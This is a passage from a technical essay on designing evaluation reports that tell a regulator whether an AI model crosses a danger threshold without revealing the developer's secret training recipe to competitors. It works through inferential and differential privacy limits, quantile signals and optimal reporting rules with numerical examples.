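| ln 10 ≈ 2.30 | 10 times | 52.6% | 90.9% | 98.9% |

The effect of a given ε depends on what the competitor already believes. With ε = ln 2, a competitor who gave recipe A a 10% chance still thinks it unlikely after the most revealing report possible, but one who started at even odds now favours one recipe. The limit also does not cap how certain a competitor can be. A competitor who was already 90% sure from other sources stays at least that sure under any ε, unless the report happens to count against that belief.

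### Mutual information and other averages

Engineers often measure leakage by mutual information, the average amount by which a report reduces uncertainty about the secret, in bits:

$$I(S;T) = \sum_{s,t} P(s,t)\, \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid t)}{P(s)}.$$

A secret with two equally likely values holds one bit. Plain publication in the example reveals 0.28 bits. If the developer instead published the recipe itself one time in twenty, chosen at random, and otherwise published nothing, it would reveal only 0.05 bits on average, even though the competitor would learn the whole secret whenever the recipe was published.

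| Reporting rule | Mutual information | Competitor's chance of guessing the recipe | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain result | 0.28 bits | 80% | 1.39 |
| True result with probability 3/4 | 0.07 bits | 65% | 0.62 |
| Recipe itself one time in twenty | 0.05 bits | 52.5% | No finite ε |

By mutual information, the last rule is the safest of the three, and inferential privacy forbids it however large ε is.

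*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an even starker case, credited to Smith, in which the secret is a random 80-bit number. One rule reveals the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. Another always reveals the first 11 bits. An observer can guess the secret at least one time in eight under the first rule, but only one time in 2⁶⁹ under the second. Yet the second rule leaks more when leakage is measured by mutual information, at 11 bits against about 10.2.

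Issa and his co-authors instead propose maximal leakage, the logarithm of the largest factor by which a report can raise an observer's chance of guessing anything about the secret. This measure gives the right result for Smith's example, but it still averages over reports, so the one-in-twenty rule would score as fairly safe, with a factor of only 1.05. They state that they assume a designer who tolerates a rare disaster. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2022) removes the averaging by measuring each report separately, as inferential privacy does.

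An average is sometimes a suitable measure. A developer with many minor secrets might accept losing one in twenty of them, and a limit on the average leaves the regulator with more information than a limit on every report would. An average is much less suitable for a recipe that took years to develop, since the developer can lose it only once.

Counting bits is also a poor way to measure what the regulator gains. The alarm rule and the all-clear rule both carry 0.31 bits about danger, but a regulator that can use one gains nothing from the other. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) makes the general point that comparing how much information two sources carry does not show which is better for a decision.

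### Choosing which secrets to protect, and from whom

Differential privacy is the best-known limit of this kind, and the US Census Bureau, Google and Microsoft have all adopted it. It applies the e^ε limit only to neighbouring values of the secret. In its original use, two databases are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Two training recipes would be neighbours if they differed in one choice, such as the data mix or the amount of reinforcement learning.

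This protects whole recipes much less well. If a recipe consists of three yes-or-no choices, two opposite recipes differ in all three, and a report can change the odds between them by a factor of e^(3ε). With ε = ln 2, that factor is eight, which can raise a competitor's confidence in one recipe over its opposite from 50% to 89%.

Correlation between choices weakens the protection further. Ghosh and Kleinberg use the example of identical twins whose records always match. A rule that protects each record at ε protects each twin only at 2ε, because the report reflects both records. With n identical people, each is protected only at nε. Similarly, if a developer always combines heavy reinforcement learning with a lot of laboratory data, anything a competitor learns about one also applies to the other, so it can learn twice as much about each. Inferential privacy avoids the problem by directly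 limiting the competitor's final beliefs.

The weak point of inferential privacy is its assumption that the developer knows what the competitor knows. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's framework in *Pufferfish* relaxes this assumption. A developer using it would list the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that observers must not be able to tell apart, and a range of probability models that different observers might hold. The e^ε limit must then hold for every listed pair under every listed model. Wang and colleagues show that this reduces to inferential privacy when there is only one model, and Kifer and Machanavajjhala warn that relying on a single model is one way to create a bad privacy definition.

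The two-recipe example shows why. Suppose the developer assumed that the rates of crossing the threshold were 0.8 and 0.2, but a well-informed competitor knows they are 0.9 and 0.1. The noisy rule's likelihood ratio is then 0.70/0.30, which raises the smallest ε from 0.62 to 0.85. A developer that had listed both possibilities would have noticed this increase. But it can't list every possibility. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also point out that protecting a release without making any assumptions leaves it hardly more useful than releasing nothing.

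The privacy guarantee also depends on which pairs of values must stay hard to tell apart. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) represents these pairs as lines in a graph, where each point is a possible value of the secret. Lines between all the points give inferential privacy, and lines between neighbours alone give differential privacy. A developer could also choose a graph between these two.

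Suppose a training run was small, medium or large, and competitors consider the three equally likely. If the developer draws lines from small to medium and from medium to large, with ε = ln 2, a report can lead competitors to assign probabilities of 14% to small, 29% to medium and 57% to large. Adding a line from small to large would cap the probability of a large run at 50%. The developer might still leave that line out if competitors could soon tell a small run from a large one anyway, for example from the size of the developer's data centres. The regulator would then get a more informative report, and competitors would gain little.

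### Who should set ε

The mathematics works for any ε, and experience with personal data offers little guidance on which value to choose. Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, contrast early advice to use values such as 0.01, 0.1, ln 2 or ln 3 with the values large organisations later used: 8.6 for a US map of where people live and work, 14 for Apple's iOS and the equivalent of 17.14 for the 2020 census. An ε of 8.6 would be almost meaningless as a limit on what competitors learn about a recipe, since a report could turn even odds into odds of more than 5,000 to one.

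Kazan and Reiter suggest that an organisation decide how far it would let an observer's probability rise from each starting point, convert each limit into an ε and use the smallest. In their illustration, an organisation might accept a tenfold rise from 0.1% but only a 1.2-fold rise from 40%. Applied directly to a competitor's odds on a recipe, these limits give ε = 2.31 and ε = 0.33, so the organisation would use 0.33. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) takes a similar approach based on odds and notes that there is still no standard method.

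Neither paper deals with trade secrets, where the harm is largely financial and so, in principle, easier to estimate. A competitor's gain from a report is the value of the better decisions it can make. Suppose a competitor can try only one of two recipes this year, and choosing the right one is worth $100 million to it. At even odds, it expects $50 million. Under ε = ln 2, its chance of choosing correctly is at most 66.7%, so the report is worth at most about $17 million to it. Under ε = ln 4, the maximum is $30 million. The developer's loss could be larger if several competitors read the report, or much smaller if they would have found the better recipe within months anyway.

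The developer has the best information for such an estimate but also a reason to exaggerate it. The regulator knows what it needs the report for, but it doesn't bear the loss when a secret gets out, so it may give that loss too little weight. Ghosh and Kleinberg write for a policy-maker who sets a privacy standard and lets the people releasing the data choose the method. A similar division would suit AI evaluations. The regulator would set ε after hearing the developer's evidence on cost, and the developer would choose the most informative rule that meets that limit. The regulator might even want a stricter limit than the commercial harm justifies, if it shares Anthropic's concern that some results could speed up other developers. It should also set ε separately for each secret, since a method that most rivals have probably found needs far less protection than a new one.

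## The most informative report that reveals nothing about the secret

A report can be useful even when the danger depends on the recipe and no report may shift a competitor's beliefs about the recipe at all (ε = 0). In the two-recipe example, the developer can still, 40% of the time, tell the regulator for certain whether the model is dangerous.

### The best report on a yes-or-no result

He and colleagues give a procedure that always produces the best private rule for a yes-or-no result. The developer starts from p, the probability that a model made with its recipe crosses the threshold. If its model crossed, the developer draws a random number between 1 − p and 1. If not, it draws one between 0 and 1 − p. It then publishes the number.

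The number reveals nothing about the recipe because it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under either one. Under recipe A, the 80% of models that cross get numbers spread evenly above 0.2, and the other 20% get numbers spread evenly below it. Under recipe B, the 20% that cross get numbers spread evenly above 0.8, and the other 80% get numbers spread evenly below it.

The regulator can still learn the result from the number in some cases. If the number is above 0.8, the model crosses the threshold under either recipe, and if it is below 0.2, the model does not. If it is in between, the model crosses under A but not under B, so a regulator that doesn't know the recipe has to guess. The exact position within each range adds no information about the result, so the developer can publish "crosses", "does not cross" or "unresolved" instead. For example, a model from recipe A that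 crosses gets a number between 0.2 and 1, so the developer reports "crosses" with probability 0.25 and "unresolved" otherwise.

The 100 models in the example would then receive these reports:

| | Models | "Crosses" | "Unresolved" | "Does not cross" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A, crosses | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Recipe A, does not cross | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recipe B, crosses | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
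| Recipe B, does not cross | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

Half of the models behind each report come from recipe A, so the competitor's estimate that a model came from recipe A stays at 50% whichever report it reads. The regulator knows the result in 40 of 100 cases and guesses in the other 60, getting half of those right, so its best yes-or-no judgement is right 70% of the time. If the noise didn't depend on the recipe, the regulator would be right only 50% of the time, because any report that revealed nothing about the recipe would also reveal nothing about the result.

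The report either reveals the result or leaves the regulator's estimate at 50%, where it started. The regulator therefore gets exactly 40% of the benefit of plain publication, whatever decision it faces.

How much privacy costs depends on how strongly the recipe affects the result. If q_A and q_B are the probabilities of crossing under the two recipes, and q_A is the larger, Wang and colleagues write the optimal rule as

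$$P(\text{crosses}) = q_B, \qquad P(\text{unresolved}) = q_A - q_B, \qquad P(\text{does not cross}) = 1 - q_A.$$

With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the regulator would learn the result 80% of the time, but only 2% of the time with rates of 0.99 and 0.01.

The same procedure works for more than two recipes. Suppose a third, equally likely recipe produces a dangerous model half the time. If the number is above 0.8 or below 0.2, the regulator still learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the middle range now splits in two. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the model crosses under two of the three recipes, so the regulator puts the probability of danger at 67%. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it crosses under only one, so the probability is 33%. The developer needs at most one more possible report than there are different crossing rates.

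### Why no other private rule does better

The developer can't give certain answers more often because only dangerous models can get a report that proves danger. Only 20% of recipe B's models are dangerous, so at most 20% of them can get such a report, and privacy requires the same share for recipe A. Proof of safety has the same limit, because only 20% of recipe A's models are safe.

Other rules might seem to do better by giving many uncertain but useful answers, such as "80% likely to be dangerous". To rule this out, suppose the developer adds enough detail to its report that anyone who also knew the recipe could work out the result. It can do this without revealing the recipe, and the extra detail can't hurt the regulator. Every report then falls into one of four groups:

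| What the report means | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dangerous under both recipes | x |
| Dangerous under A only | 0.8 − x |
| Dangerous under B only | 0.2 − x |
| Safe under both recipes | x |

The regulator is certain after a report from the first or last group and at 50% after any other. Raising x therefore makes it certain more often and leaves the other reports just as informative. Probabilities can't be negative, so x can be at most 0.2, which gives the rule above. Every other private rule is a garbling of this one.

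He and colleagues prove the general result using George Lorentz's 1949 theorem about which shapes in a square can be reconstructed completely from their projections onto its sides. Tomography, the technique behind medical scanners, raises the same problem. Part of the proof can be explained in terms of reporting rules. If two different private rules led to the same beliefs, the developer could toss a coin to choose between them. The report and the recipe together would then no longer always determine the result, so the developer could publish more information about the result without revealing the recipe, which means neither rule could have been the best.

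The proof also implies that even the best private report leaves out more information about the danger than the recipe reveals. The yes-or-no answer contains one bit, and the recipe reveals 0.28 bits of it. A private report can't repeat what the recipe reveals, so it can carry at most the remaining 0.72 bits. The best one carries only 0.4, and He and colleagues show that some shortfall is unavoidable whenever the recipe affects the result without determining it.

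The best rule is the same for every decision, so one body can write reports for many readers. He et al. suggest a single agency that assesses job applicants for all employers. Similarly, one evaluator could report on a model to several governments with different safety laws.

### Scores with many values

A verdict leaves out most of what an evaluation measures. A developer that wants to report a score can instead report how that score compares with the scores of other models made with the same recipe.

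Suppose scores on a test follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and a mean of 60 under recipe A and 40 under recipe B. A model scores 65. If the developer published this score, a competitor who had considered the two recipes equally likely would become about 95% confident in recipe A, because a score of 65 is 20 times as likely under A. The developer instead reports "69th percentile for its recipe", which means a score of 65 under recipe A and 45 under recipe B. Each percentile is equally likely under either recipe, so the competitor learns nothing about which one the developer used.

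The regulator now knows that the score is either 65 or 45, with equal probability. If the danger threshold is 70, the model must be below it. Any report up to the 84th percentile rules out a score above 70, so in 84% of cases the regulator can be sure that the model is safe. It can almost never be sure that a model is dangerous, because 70 is three standard deviations above recipe B's mean.

Strack and Yang (2023), in *Privacy Preserving Signals*, proved that all private reports come from percentiles in this way. By their theorem, a report preserves privacy if and only if it is a garbling of a reordered quantile signal. The quantile signal is the percentile expressed as a number between 0 and 1:

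$$q = F(y \mid s),$$

where F(y | s) is the share of models made with recipe s that score y or less. If many models get the same score, the developer picks q at random from the range they share. For a yes-or-no result, this gives the same random number as the procedure of He and colleagues.

Reordering means changing which percentiles share a report, separately for each recipe, while keeping each report's frequency the same under every recipe. For example, the developer could publish q under recipe A and 1 − q under recipe B. A report of 0.69 would then mean a score of 65 under A or 35 under B. This changes what the regulator learns about the score, but the competitor still learns nothing about the recipe.

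Strack and Yang developed the theorem for cases such as bank loans, where a lender's decisions must not depend on race or sex. A bank can estimate the percentiles for each group from thousands of borrowers. An AI developer may have trained only one large model with a given recipe, so it would have to estimate the spread of scores from smaller models or repeated small runs. Extreme percentiles would be especially uncertain, and those may matter most for dangerous abilities.

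The theorem also covers cases where competitors already know part of the secret. The developer can compute the percentile among only the models that share the public facts. Suppose everyone knows that the training run was unusually large, and that size adds 15 points under either recipe. The 69th percentile now means a score of 80 under one recipe or 60 under the other, so the regulator can take full account of the size without learning anything about the rest of the recipe.

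### When there is more than one best rule

Strack and Yang also proved that every reordered quantile signal is undominated, meaning that no other private rule is more informative. But they count information about the result and the secret together, so an undominated rule can be useless to a regulator that cares only about the result. In the yes-or-no example, reversing the percentiles for recipe B would make a number below 0.2 mean no crossing under A and a crossing under B, and a number above 0.2 mean the opposite. Anyone who knew the recipe could read off the result, but the regulator would still put the chance of a crossing at 50%.

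Even for a regulator that cares only about the result, there can be several best rules once there are three possible results. Suppose a test puts models at level 0 (below both of a developer's thresholds), level 1 (above the lower one only) or level 2 (above both). Models made with recipe A are equally likely to be at level 0 or 1, and those made with recipe B at level 1 or 2. He and colleagues and Strack and Yang both analyse an example with these probabilities. The developer has two obvious private rules:

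- It can report whether the model is in the lower or upper half for its recipe. The regulator then knows that the level is 0 or 1, or that it is 1 or 2.
- It can report whether the model is at level 1. The regulator then knows either that the level is exactly 1 or that it is 0 or 2.

A regulator deciding how strict to be would prefer the first rule, because the second gives an average level of 1 whatever the report. But a regulator might instead have to decide whether to approve safeguards designed for level 1, which would be wasted on a level 0 model and too weak for a level 2 model. Under the second rule, it would know from the report whether the safeguards were right, whereas either report under the first rule would leave a 50% chance that they were.

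He and colleagues show that choosing between the two rules at random is also optimal, whatever the probabilities. With three or more levels, the developer may therefore need to know how the regulator will use the report, and a single report for several governments may serve some of them poorly.

This problem may be smaller in practice than it looks. Strack and Yang proved that the plain percentile, without reordering, is best for any regulator whose decision depends only on the average score it expects. Under any other private rule, the regulator's expected scores after each report are less spread out around the same overall average. In the example with normal scores, "69th percentile" gives an expected score of 55, and the true score is always 10 points above or below that. With the reversed percentiles, the expected score is always 50, so the report doesn't help the regulator estimate the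 score. For a yes-or-no result, the probability of danger is an average of zeros and ones, so there is a single best rule.

The plain percentile is also best when higher scores make stricter action more worthwhile. Most safety rules probably have this form, since regulators generally want stronger safeguards for more capable models. A developer that doesn't know what its readers will decide could reasonably publish the plain percentile.

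### Using the secret to hide it

The developer has to look at the secret in order to hide it, though this may seem odd or even suspicious. Keeping the recipe from whoever writes the report would not help, because the result is itself a clue to the recipe. Lenders face the same difficulty. A bank that ignores race but uses postcodes can still discriminate, because postcodes are correlated with race. To remove the effect of that correlation, the bank has to know both race and postcode.

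*Information-Theoretic Privacy-Preserving Schemes Based On Perfect Privacy* calls the two situations "full data observation", where the rule can use both the secret and the result, and "public data observation", where it can use only the result.

The distinction this 2023 paper draws can determine whether a report can be both private and informative. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (2017) shows that when the secret and the result are jointly normal, no rule that uses only the result can produce such a report, but a rule that uses both the secret and the result can.

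One exception is the example with scores averaging 60 and 40, where a score's distance from 50 has the same distribution under both recipes. A developer could therefore report "15 points from 50" without looking at the recipe or revealing it, though the regulator would not know whether the score was 65 or 35. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) gives the exact condition under which such reports exist. They depend on a lucky symmetry and may not answer the regulator's question.

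Before accepting a rule that uses the secret recipe, a regulator should understand that an outside tester who doesn't know the recipe can't apply the rule. Either the tester passes the result to the developer, which then writes the report, or the developer has to trust the tester with the recipe.

The other is that equally dangerous models get different treatment. The developer reports "crosses" for every dangerous model from recipe B but for only a quarter of those from recipe A. It always reveals results that are surprising for the recipe and usually withholds the expected ones. This keeps the reports equally common under both recipes, though it looks unfair. He and colleagues compare the problem to a government that wants to reveal the location of an enemy weapons site without exposing an informant who probably lives nearby. The government would have to be most careful about the sites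 closest to the informant.

### What a regulator can do with "unresolved"

"Unresolved" means that the developer knows the result and has withheld it under a rule it announced in advance. It doesn't mean that the test failed or that the developer is unsure. He et al. assume that whoever writes the report knows the truth exactly, but a real developer knows only what its tests show, so even "crosses" is only as reliable as those tests.

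The regulator should interpret "unresolved" in light of how common dangerous models are. Every unresolved model is dangerous if it came from recipe A and safe if it came from recipe B, so the probability of danger equals the probability that the developer used recipe A. In the main example this is 50%, the same as before the report. But with crossing rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of danger is 20% before the report and "unresolved" raises it to 50%, which would be a serious warning even though it reveals nothing about the recipe.

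Treating unresolved models as safe would be a mistake when the threshold concerns something like biological weapons. In the main example, 30 of the 50 dangerous models are unresolved. A regulator could instead announce beforehand that it will treat "unresolved" as "crosses" and require safeguards. This would cover every dangerous model and exempt 20 of the 50 safe ones. To protect their secret, the developers of the other 30 safe models, all from recipe B, would pay for unnecessary safeguards.

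The regulator could publish this decision without helping competitors, because the decision depends only on the report. The regulator would have to be more careful about asking for the result of an unresolved test, because anyone who later learned that result could work out the recipe.

If a regulator required a yes or no instead of accepting "unresolved", the developer could toss a coin for each unresolved model. Its answers would be right 70% of the time, but the regulator couldn't tell the certain answers from the guesses. If the regulator needed to be 80% sure before taking a product off the market, it could act on "crosses" under the original rule but never on a "yes" that might have come from a coin toss.

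Xu and Zhao think perfect privacy may be too demanding in practice, and the example supports them when the recipe strongly affects the danger. The regulator then gets no answer about 60 of the 100 models, and the developer may not need a competitor's estimate to stay at exactly 50%.

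## The most informative report when some leakage is allowed

Suppose the developer in the two-recipe example lets each report double a competitor's odds on a recipe, which is the limit ε = ln 2. The competitor's confidence in either recipe can then rise from 50% to at most 66.7%. In 60% of cases, the regulator learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, up from 40% under perfect privacy, and it gets useful evidence in the rest.

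Wang and colleagues started from the zero-leakage rule of He and colleagues and worked out the form of the best rules for a yes-or-no result under any such limit. With two recipes, a formula gives the best rule for every regulator. With three or more, the developer needs a computer to find the best rule and may have to know what the regulator will decide.

### Drawing a reporting rule as a grid

Wang and colleagues draw a reporting rule as a grid with a row for each recipe and a column for each report. A row's height is the probability of that recipe. A cell's width is the probability of that report if the developer used that recipe, so the widths in each row add up to 100%. A cell's shading shows how likely the model is to be dangerous, given both the recipe and the report.

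A competitor can learn about the recipe only from differences in width within a column, and the privacy limit means that no cell may be more than e^ε times as wide as another cell in the same column. Under perfect privacy, all the cells in a column are equally wide, so the column is a rectangle. With ε = ln 2, one cell can be twice as wide as another, as in the best rule for the two-recipe example:

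| | "Crosses" | "Higher concern" | "Lower concern" | "Does not cross" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 40%, dangerous | 26.7%, dangerous | 13.3%, dangerous | 20%, safe |
| Recipe B | 20%, dangerous | 13.3%, safe | 26.7%, safe | 40%, safe |
| How often the report appears | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Regulator's probability of danger | 100% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Competitor's probability of recipe A | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

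"Higher concern" and "lower concern" replace the "unresolved" report used under the zero-leakage rule. This raises the accuracy of the regulator's best yes-or-no judgement from 70% to 86.7%.

The developer could apply this rule by rolling a die. If a model from recipe A crosses the threshold, the developer reports "crosses" on a roll of 1 to 3, "higher concern" on 4 or 5, and "lower concern" on 6. If a model from recipe B doesn't cross, the developer reports "does not cross" on 1 to 3, "lower concern" on 4 or 5, and "higher concern" on 6. The developer always reports "crosses" for a model from recipe B that crosses and "does not cross" for a model from recipe A that doesn't.

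### Why the best rules look like this

No cell in the table contains both dangerous and safe models, so anyone who knew the recipe could work out the result from the report. Wang and colleagues prove that every best rule has this property. Suppose a developer issued the same report for 10 models from recipe A, 6 of them dangerous, and 10 safe models from recipe B. The regulator would put the probability of danger at 30%. The developer could instead issue one version of the report for the 6 dangerous models and 6 of the recipe B models, and another for the remaining 4 models from each recipe. With either version, the competitor would still put the probability of recipe A at 50%, but the regulator would put the probability of danger at 50% for the first version and 0% for the second, so splitting the report makes it more informative.

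A report that leaves the regulator in doubt must also reach the privacy limit. The zero-leakage rule gave "unresolved" to 30 dangerous models from recipe A and 30 safe ones from recipe B. If the odds may double, the developer can split these 60 models into two groups, one with 20 from A and 10 from B, and the other with 10 from A and 20 from B. The regulator's probability of danger then moves from 50% to 66.7% for the first group and 33.3% for the second. Wang and colleagues show that, with any number of recipes, an inconclusive report has exactly two cell widths, one e^ε times the other. If a recipe's cell had a width in between, the developer could split the report in half and move a little of that recipe from one half to the other, which would give the regulator a different probability of danger for each half. Conclusive reports don't have to reach the limit, because a regulator that is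 already certain would gain nothing from splitting them further.

The cells in a best rule also follow a particular order. If the recipes are listed from most to least likely to produce a dangerous model, and the reports from most to least alarming, the dangerous cells fill the top left corner of the grid. Suppose instead that report X meant danger only under recipe B, report Y meant danger only under recipe A, and X was at least as alarming as Y. The developer could swap a safe recipe A model in X for a dangerous recipe A model in Y. Each report would still cover the same number of models from each recipe, so the competitor would learn nothing more, but X would become more alarming and Y less so, widening the gap between them. If Y was the more alarming report, swapping two of recipe B's models would also widen the gap. A similar argument puts the wide dangerous cells at the top left and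 the wide safe cells at the bottom right.

For perfect privacy, He and colleagues completed their proof with Lorentz's theorem. That theorem no longer applies when the cells in a column differ in width, so Wang and colleagues give conditions that every best rule must meet, but a rule can meet them all without being the best.

Even so, the conditions greatly narrow the search. A rule could in principle have infinitely many different reports, but Wang and colleagues conclude that 3|S| + 1 are always enough, where |S| is the number of recipes. For ten recipes, that is 31. The limit exists because everything that either reader can learn from an inconclusive report depends on three positions in the list of recipes: where the dangerous cells end, where the wide dangerous cells end, and where the wide safe cells begin. From each report to the next less alarming one, these positions can shift in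 only one direction, and at least one of them has to shift, or the developer could merge the two reports without losing anything. Since the list of recipes is finite, only a limited number of shifts is possible.

### The formula for two recipes

That limit would allow seven reports for two recipes, but four are enough. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities of crossing the threshold under the two recipes, with q_A the larger, and let r = e^ε. The order of the cells already fixes two of the widths, because all of recipe B's dangerous models get "crosses" and all of recipe A's safe models get "does not cross":

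$$P(\text{crosses} \mid B) = q_B, \qquad P(\text{does not cross} \mid A) = 1 - q_A.$$

The developer wants to report "crosses" for as large a share of recipe A's models as possible, and "does not cross" for as large a share of recipe B's, since these reports settle the question. The privacy limit caps these shares at r·q_B and r·(1 − q_A), respectively. Wang and colleagues show that both shares can reach their highest feasible values together, and that the resulting rule is best for every decision. The other models get an inconclusive report, which is exactly r times as common under one recipe as under the other.

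| Would the plain result break the limit? | Reports needed | Recipe B's share of inconclusive reports |
|---|---|---|
| No | "Crosses" and "does not cross" | None |
| Only "crosses" would, or both would and q_A ≤ r/(1 + r) | Also "higher concern" | q_A/r − q_B |
| Only "does not cross" would, or both would and q_B ≥ 1/(1 + r) | Also "lower concern" | 1 − q_B − r(1 − q_A) |
| Both would, q_A > r/(1 + r) and q_B < 1/(1 + r) | All four | "Higher concern": 1/(1 + r) − q_B; "lower concern": r·q_A − r²/(1 + r) |

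Reporting "crosses" breaks the limit if q_A/q_B is greater than r, and reporting "does not cross" breaks it if (1 − q_B)/(1 − q_A) is greater than r. The main example belongs in the last row because both ratios are 4, q_A = 0.8 is above 2/3, and q_B = 0.2 is below 1/3. "Higher concern" then covers 1/3 − 0.2 = 13.3% of recipe B's models, as in the grid.

If danger is uncommon under both recipes, only the alarming results need blurring. Take crossing rates of 0.3 and 0.1, again with ε = ln 2. A safe result is only 1.29 times as likely under recipe B as under recipe A, which is well within the limit, but a dangerous result is three times as likely under A. Out of 100 models from each recipe, the reports would be:

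| | "Crosses" | "Higher concern" | "Does not cross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Recipe B | 10 | 5 | 85 |

The regulator is certain 92.5% of the time, compared with 80% under perfect privacy. Every dangerous model gets one of the two alarming reports, so requiring safeguards after either one catches all 40 dangerous models and burdens only 5 of the 160 safe ones.

Allowing a little leakage helps much less if the recipe almost determines the result. With rates of 0.99 and 0.01, doubling the competitor's odds raises the share of certain answers only from 2% to 3%. The regulator's yes-or-no judgement would be right 68% of the time, but almost entirely because the report hints at the recipe, so the regulator learns little more than the competitor does.

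### What the regulator gains from each level of leakage

The formula gives the following figures for the main example at several privacy limits. The last column shows the best rule that adds noise without using the recipe.

| ε | Competitor's confidence, at most | Regulator is certain | Regulator judges correctly | Correct if the noise ignores the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
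| 0.1 | 52.5% | 42.1% | 72.5% | 54.2% |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 66.7% | 60% | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 74.4% | 93.1% | 88.5% |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To calculate the last column, let q be the probability the regulator assigns to danger after a report. If the noise doesn't depend on the recipe, the competitor's probability of recipe A is 0.2 + 0.6q, so it stays at or below 66.7% only if q is at most 77.8%. The developer can reach this limit by reporting the true result with probability 7/9 and the opposite result otherwise.

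A reporting rule that uses the recipe therefore adds 20 percentage points to the regulator's accuracy under perfect privacy, about 9 points at ε = ln 2, and nothing at ε = ln 4, where the developer can publish the plain result. An outside tester who doesn't know the recipe has to use the simpler rule, but the regulator loses less accuracy as the leakage limit loosens.

Under perfect privacy, the regulator gets 40% of the benefit of plain publication, whatever it has to decide. At ε = ln 2, it gets between 60% and 73%, depending on the decision. A regulator that acts only when it is more than 80% sure gets 60%, because a report of "higher concern" doesn't make it sure enough to act. One that acts when it is more than 50% sure gets 73%. A cautious regulator that requires safeguards after every report except "does not cross" would still cover every dangerous model, and it would exempt 30 of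 the 50 safe ones, up from 20 under perfect privacy.

Wang and colleagues report larger gains in their examples. They took two equally likely secrets, varied the probabilities of the result under each, and used three measures of a decision-maker's payoff, all of which are zero if the reader still considers the secrets equally likely after seeing the report. Compared with perfect privacy, the best payoff was up to twice as high at ε = ln 3 and up to five times as high at ε = 2 ln 3. Crossing rates of 0.75 and 0.25 give exactly the twofold gain, and rates of 0.9 and 0.1 give exactly the fivefold gain. In both cases, the limit is just loose enough to allow publishing the result unaltered.

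They call this a small relaxation of privacy, but a developer with a valuable recipe might disagree, since ε = 2 ln 3 lets a competitor go from 50% to 90% confidence. They also prove that the gain can be arbitrarily large for any ε above zero, but the proof works by raising the stakes of the decision. The payoff in their example is (1 + e^ε)/2 times the payoff under perfect privacy, so the gain is only about 5% at ε = 0.1.

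### Three or more recipes

With three recipes, there may be no rule that suits every regulator. Suppose ε = ln 2 and a third recipe, C, is as likely as A and B and produces a dangerous model half the time. The developer could give certain answers 66.7% of the time, the most the limit allows. After any other report, the regulator would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 60% or 40%, and it would be right 86.7% of the time overall. If the developer instead gave certain answers 64.4% of the time, it could leave the regulator at 75% or 25% after the other reports, and the regulator would be right 91.1% of the time overall.

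No permitted rule can match both. Giving as many certain answers as possible leaves only 20% of recipe C's models for the inconclusive reports, but 40% of A's and 40% of B's. Since no cell may be more than twice as wide as another in its column, A and B must both be exactly twice as wide as C in every inconclusive report, so the developer can't use those reports to separate A from B. A regulator that acts only when it is certain would do only slightly better with the rule that gives more certain answers, while one that has to say yes or no every time would do noticeably better with the other rule.

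Wang and colleagues therefore start from the regulator's payoffs and compute the best rule for them. Their algorithm finds the best rule for each possible pattern of wide and narrow cells, then keeps the best overall. Within a pattern, the regulator's probability of danger after each inconclusive report is fixed, so the algorithm only has to choose how often each report appears. The average payoff is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the privacy limit and the crossing rates are linear conditions on them, so the algorithm can find the best frequencies for each pattern by solving one linear program.

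The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of recipes. The simplest method lists every combination of wide and narrow cells and discards those in the wrong order. Three recipes have 54 cells to label, so the method must list 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) combinations. Wang and colleagues leave faster methods to future work.

A single linear program can replace this search. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) studies a related problem in which people release noisy versions of their own private data. The best rules there also use only likelihood ratios of 1, e^ε and e^−ε. The paper's linear program includes every pattern of these ratios as a possible report, and its solution gives how often to use each one. This takes 2ⁿ variables for n possible values. *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025) shows that any private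 rule in that setting combines one of these extreme rules with another rule, so considering only the extreme ones loses nothing.

The same approach works for danger verdicts, because each pattern determines the regulator's payoff. It takes about (n + 1)·2ⁿ variables for n recipes. That is around 11,000 for 10 recipes, which an ordinary computer can handle, but 33 billion for 30.

A developer can also reduce the number of recipes by grouping those with the same crossing rate, since treating them alike doesn't help a competitor tell them apart. A developer with a thousand possible recipes could sort them into ten bands with similar crossing rates and compute the best rule for the bands. It would then have to check how much the reports reveal about differences within each band.

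### Building the report in two stages

Xu and Zhao's *Privacy-Constrained Signals* gives a more general construction that covers results with many values and other kinds of privacy limit. The developer first releases the permitted information about the secret, with as little other information as possible. The developer then adds the best report that reveals nothing further about the secret, using Strack and Yang's reordered percentiles separately for each first-stage message.

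In the two-recipe example with ε = ln 2, the first stage is a hint, "leans A" or "leans B", that leaves the competitor 66.7% confident in one of the recipes. The developer gives "leans A" to two-thirds of recipe A's models, all of which are dangerous, and to one-third of recipe B's models, 60% of which are dangerous. Within this group, the crossing rates are 1 for recipe A and 0.6 for recipe B, so under the zero-leakage rule the developer reports "crosses" 60% of the time and "unresolved" 40% of the time. "Leans B" is the mirror image. Together, the hint and the verdict give the same four reports as the formula, with "leans A, unresolved" in place of "higher concern".

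The first stage has to reveal as little else as possible because the second stage can't undo a disclosure. Xu and Zhao prove that the first stage is minimal if each belief about the secret comes with only one belief about everything else. If two hints made the competitor equally confident in recipe A but gave the regulator different probabilities of danger, the developer could merge them and leave that difference to the second stage.

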